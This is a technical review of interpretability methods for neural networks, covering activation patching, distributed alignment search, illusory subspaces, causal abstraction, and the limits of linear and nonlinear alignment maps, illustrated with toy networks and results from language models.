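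Makelov and colleagues raise this possibility and give reasons for thinking it less likely. It would be strange for a network to contain, in many places, strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The random-weight result suggests that the MLP's particular weights hardly matter. Their argument implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains a direction like this. It would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task, because circuits, the sets of components that a network uses for particular tasks, seem to be sparse.

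The appeal to sparse circuits also depends on auxiliary assumptions. Wang and colleagues intervened on whole components and found that the layer 8 MLP contributes little, but such interventions cannot reveal subspaces that cancel inside a component. Makelov and colleagues also assume that attention heads and MLPs are the right units for an explanation. They acknowledge that the case for calling the direction illusory is much weaker if researchers may freely mix the activations of different components. They argue that heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, so explanations that respect the boundaries between them should be simpler. This is a reason to prefer such explanations, but none of the patches in the experiment test it.

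### Activations that never occur normally

On either description, the patch in the toy network creates a hidden state, (3, 2, 1), that no input produces. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that this is common. They found that DAS, sparse autoencoders and patches that add the average difference between two classes all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

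Some of these departures are harmless. Adding a vector in the null space of the next weights doesn't change what the next layer receives. Others activate hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs. In one small constructed network, adding the average difference between classes A and B makes the network classify both of its class B inputs as A. For one of them, the change depends entirely on a hidden neuron that is inactive on every natural input. The patch has the predicted effect but doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

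Whether a departure from natural activations does harm depends on the claim being tested. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the patched state (3, 2, 1) differs from the natural state for input 5, (5, 0, 5), only by a vector in the null space of the output weights. The departure is therefore harmless for a claim about what the output weights compute as a whole, but harmful for a claim about which hidden neuron carries x. Patching the third neuron also produces an unnatural state, (1, 0, 5), so a rule against unnatural states would reject that patch too. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that reduced the departures in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering IIA, but they caution that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways.

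In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive when the models ran normally on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the pathways involved unusual activity in individual neurons, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes worked mostly through them. Using a patched activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbours to identify successes that depended on a planted pathway did worse than chance.

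This shows that DAS will use hidden pathways if they exist. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of this in at most 0.8% of successful patches. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found signs of it in about 30% of successful patches on one grammar task, but only when they prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to be genuine. Their check can miss a pathway in which every neuron stays within its normal range. They also patched only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had expected fewer problems, so the low figures provide little evidence about patches inside MLPs.

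### When a part does more than the whole

Patching the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 cuts the logit difference by 140.7%, but patching the entire residual stream, which contains that direction, cuts it by only 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how patching a part can have a larger effect than patching the whole, and why DAS tends to find such parts.

Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w list how fast the output changes with each entry of the activation. To first order, treating w as constant, patching the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Patching only along a unit vector v changes it by (w·v)(Δ·v). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ. Patching along one direction can change the output more than patching the whole activation only if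 the other directions' combined effect is in the opposite direction.

In their two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, as does patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the inputs differ. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching at right angles to that direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect because patching along it also changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, which is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

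DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so training pushes v towards directions with excess effects. In the three-neuron network, where the first-order formula is exact, one direction changes the output from 1 to about 9.3 when the researcher patches from input 5. Training for an output of exactly 5 would avoid that direction, but it wouldn't show which direction the network uses, because (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0)/√2 would both produce 5.

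Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the explanation on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. When DAS was trained with cross-entropy, its effect was larger than that in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. They then changed only the objective, to a squared error that trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input. Starting from the same directions, DAS then had an effect that differed from that of changing the input by a median of 3.0%.

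Earlier in the network, they compared DAS with whole-activation patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six smaller models, and DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. Training DAS to match the full effect of changing the input did not solve the problem here, because a single site normally produces only part of that effect. Training it to match the effect of whole-activation patching at the same site removed most of the excess.

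They recommend a check for any learned direction:

1. Patch the whole activation at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and use whichever setting gives the site the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that effect, and do not count any excess as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If whole-activation patching has no clear positive effect, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

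They also advise repeating the learned patch with later attention patterns held fixed. Doing this in the six smaller models removed 58% of the total excess, so much of the excess came from changes in which words the later layers attended to.

Tigges and colleagues, who found the sentiment direction in GPT-2 Small, also reported a DAS direction in Pythia-1.4b that scored 109.8%, on a scale where patching the whole layer scores exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, the direction scored 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0 to 137.4%. Because that interval includes 100%, the published excess may be noise.

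Patching Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction has an effect of 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP activation has an effect of −8%, so the comparison gives no evidence that GPT-2 uses that site. Patching their residual-stream direction has about 1.14 times the effect of patching the whole activation. This larger effect doesn't mean the direction is unfaithful, since the check measures the size of an effect and not whether the direction is the one the network uses. The check also can't show whether the MLP direction is a created pathway or half of a cancelling pair, because patching the whole activation measures only the net effect of everything at the site.

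## Does causal abstraction make the assumptions explicit, and are they enough?

DAS takes its standard of success from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. To test this, a researcher must state assumptions that many patching experiments leave unstated. The hardest one to justify is the choice of which changes in the network correspond to which changes in the algorithm.

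### One intervention by hand

The usual example is the hierarchical equality task. The input has four items, and the correct output is "true" if (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then outputs whether B₁ and B₂ agree.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small network for this task. Two of its printed weights need minus signs to give the right answer when neither pair matches, and the version below includes them. If every item is 0 or 1, the first layer computes

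H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

With d = H₁ + H₂ and e = H₃ + H₄, the remaining layers compute

y = max(0, |d − e| − 0.99(d + e)),

where y = 0 stands for "true". If the first pair matches, d is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The same goes for e and the second pair.

The researcher now needs an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. A natural choice is to read B₁ from H₁ and H₂, with equal values meaning that the pair matches, and to read B₂ from H₃ and H₄ in the same way.

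In one example, the input to be patched is (0, 0, 0, 1). Only its first pair matches, so the answer is "false". The new value comes from a second input, (1, 0, 1, 1), where only the second pair matches, so the answer is also "false". If the algorithm's B₁ takes its value from the second input, neither pair counts as matching, and the output becomes "true". In the network, copying H₁ and H₂ from the second input changes the first layer from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 1). Now d and e are both 1, so y is 0 and the network also outputs "true". This is a good test because neither input gives "true" by itself.

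Every patch of this kind produces the output the algorithm predicts, because the later layers depend only on d and e, so the IIA is 100%. But suppose the researcher had mapped B₁ to H₁ alone and patched from (0, 1, 0, 0). H₁ is 0 for both inputs, so the patch changes nothing and the output stays "false", although the algorithm predicts "true". The algorithm is still right and the map is wrong, but as in Duhem's examples, the failed prediction doesn't show which of the two is at fault.

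Trained networks rarely keep variables in separate neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that computes "and". Its two hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). If the first neuron held the first input, patching it from (1, 1) into (0, 1) would change the output to "true", but the sum is only 1.54 and the output stays "false". Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees, replacing the first coordinate with the one from (1, 1) and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the output is "true". DAS searches for such rotations, and it found one with an IIA of 100% in a network trained on hierarchical equality.

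### What the researcher must state, and what stays open

The general condition is that, for every permitted intervention,

translation of (the result of the changed network) = the result of the changed algorithm.

To check a causal abstraction claim, a researcher has to specify the algorithm, the alignment map, the permitted interventions and the inputs. These interventions usually copy values that occur on some real input, so a perfect score doesn't establish what would happen if H₁ were 7, a value that no real input produces.

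The condition doesn't say which maps are acceptable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable its own block of the network.

The name a researcher gives to a block can be misleading even when the score is perfect. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by one word. They tested an algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal", and DAS reached an IIA of 100%. They then found that the part they had patched consisted of separate representations of the two words, so the patch had transferred the relation by moving both words. In the hierarchical equality network,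 they could not break down the representation of x₁ = x₂ in this way.

### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the answer to the whole task, and then outputs D₂. Nothing else in the circuit uses D₁. A researcher can still recover the two variables of the original algorithm with a map that defines B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as whether D₁ and D₂ agree.

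Suppose both pairs match, so D₁, D₂, B₁ and B₂ are all true. Changing B₁ to false while keeping B₂ true requires D₁ and D₂ to agree, so both must become false. The output changes to "false", as the algorithm predicts. But changing D₁ alone would have had no effect, so the output changed only because the translation between the two sets of variables also changed D₂.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is possible in general. With no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

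1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
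5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds a kind of lookup table. Because every input leaves a distinct activation, a map can re-encode the activations so that each new coordinate identifies the input by itself, and therefore contains enough information to work out any variable of the algorithm. Patching produces combinations of coordinates that no single input produces. The map can always be built to match each of these combinations to an unused activation for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are always enough unused ones. The match with the algorithm comes from the map, and the network contributes little beyond turning the matched activation into an output.

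### What happens when researchers train such maps

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of different complexity. Their linear maps were rotations or reflections, as in DAS. Their nonlinear maps were invertible neural networks, because patching requires running the map backwards.

In a network with three layers of 16 neurons trained on hierarchical equality, linear maps had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while nonlinear maps had a nearly perfect IIA in every layer. From the linear maps alone, one might have concluded that the network had stopped representing the two equalities separately by the third layer. But the most complex maps also reached over 80% in untrained networks, where guessing gives about 50%.

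They then tested indirect object identification in Pythia language models, using an algorithm with one variable that records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached near-perfect IIA in untrained models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability at the task. The untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain their near-perfect scores. A more likely explanation is that the maps learned the task themselves, since each was trained on a million patched examples.

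An experiment with known mechanisms supports the same point more directly. The task was "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R are each true when a particular pair of items matches. The formula "Q and (P or R)" always gives the same answer but uses different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow the first formula and another to follow the second, then tested both algorithms on both networks. With linear maps, from the second layer on, the correct algorithm scored nearly 100%, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

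The restriction to linear maps is therefore part of the evidence. As with a probe's accuracy, a high IIA is evidence only if a wrong hypothesis would probably have scored lower. A rotation cannot store a lookup table, so when it succeeds, the network's activations must already be conveniently arranged. But this experiment favoured linear maps, because the training had placed each variable in its own set of neurons. The experiment shows that linear maps can identify an algorithm that a network encodes linearly, but they may miss the right algorithm if the network encodes its variables nonlinearly.

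The experiment also bears on whether explanations are unique. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with several parts of it. Some of this is harmless, as when the hand-built equality network also implements an algorithm that computes only B₁ and then works out the rest in one step, which is a less detailed description. However, "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" are competing explanations, and with a flexible enough map the IIA gives no reason to prefer either.

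### Is linear encoding a safe assumption?

Geiger, Harding and Icard list arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax among the many tasks on which researchers have used linear methods successfully. They add that they know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly. This is weaker support for linear encoding than it seems, because nearly all of the work they list assumed that any variables present would be encoded linearly, and linear methods will not find many nonlinear variables.

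The clearest nonlinear case comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Csordás and colleagues trained some to repeat sequences and found what they called "onion" representations. As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe them, each symbol has its own direction, and the order of magnitude along that direction gives the symbol's position. If the scales for the first three positions were 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence A, B, A would be represented as 1.01 along the direction for A, because A comes first and third, and 0.1 along the direction for B. No fixed direction represents "the symbol in third place", so a rotation cannot isolate it.

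Linear maps can handle the circle of weekdays that Lee and colleagues list as a counterexample, because the circle lies in a plane and a linear map can patch the whole plane at once.

### Can generalisation replace linearity?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the two match, because a researcher can use such a map to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. An explanation should help people predict what a system will do in cases they haven't seen, since that is usually what they want to know. For example, a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by using B₁ and B₂ should also manage it with arrows. If a map relies on structure foreign to the way the network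 works, there is little reason to expect its predictions to carry over to new cases.

They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on altered versions of a task. If the task is to say whether a price falls within a range, for example, an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira.

The theorem guarantees nothing about new inputs, as one of Sutter and colleagues' tests shows. They tested an algorithm for hierarchical equality whose only variable is a copy of x₁. A nonlinear map trained on 1,000 examples reached over 99% accuracy on those same examples, but when trained on 1.28 million, it couldn't get above 55% even on the training examples. The map could memorise the smaller set without finding a general rule.

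But the maps that succeeded on untrained language models were tested on new sentences containing names used to train them. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a nonlinear map still worked perfectly and a linear one worked reasonably well. On this evidence, a demanding enough test of generalisation can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one without assuming linearity.

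This result covers only one task and one model, and a failed search is weak evidence that no map exists. Sutter and colleagues saw some maps make no progress for thousands of training steps and then suddenly improve, so a longer search might have succeeded. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a new input. Holding out sentences would have led to the wrong conclusion here, and causal abstraction has no rule that requires holding out names instead.

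### Linear maps that generalise can still mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that a problem remains even with linear maps and held-out data. A map can combine a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

For example, suppose a network has two neurons, g and n. Neuron g is 1 when the subject of a sentence is "woman" and −1 when it is "man". The next verb is plural if n is above zero, and g has no influence on it. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. A researcher tests the absurd hypothesis that feminine subjects take plural verbs, using a map with the coordinates z₁ = g and z₂ = n − g, so n = z₁ + z₂. For "man", z₁ is −1 and z₂ is 0. Patching z₁ from "woman" changes it to 1, so n becomes 1 and the verb becomes plural. The hypothesis passes the test, although gender never affects the verb when the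 network runs normally.

Rotations are less prone to this error. A patch along a single direction can transfer at most half of the difference in g to n, because the product of the two coordinates of a unit vector is never more than a half. In the example, that would raise n only to 0, which isn't enough, but a rotation would also produce a false match if the difference between the genders were larger. *Parasite Features* proves that such false matches exist for linear maps if both directions are present and the inputs are far enough apart, and a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

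In Pythia-1b, the researchers found a map that made the gender of the subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that combined a rotation with a subsequent adjustment to two coordinates had strong effects on held-out sentences, while rotations alone had weaker effects. The experiments therefore count mainly against maps slightly more flexible than those of standard DAS.

Their other main case tests a hypothesis that, unlike the gender one, researchers had seriously proposed. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and an interpretability benchmark suggested that the model might keep track of whether to carry a one. If it does, patching "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which does carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one.

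Several checks suggest that the success was spurious. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer by ten. The researchers could also use the difference in carrying to change answers by amounts other than ten, which would not be expected of a real carry variable. When they removed the two-dimensional subspace, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The small drop isn't conclusive, since later layers may have compensated. These checks also don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in Llama.

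Lin and Liu's proposal that papers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims would help readers here and take little effort. Researchers would have to report which maps they allowed, which inputs they held out and which rival algorithms they tried. But a researcher could have disclosed all of that about the carry variable and still have been wrong. The evidence against it came from further experiments on the same subspace, and researchers can get a high IIA without running those experiments.
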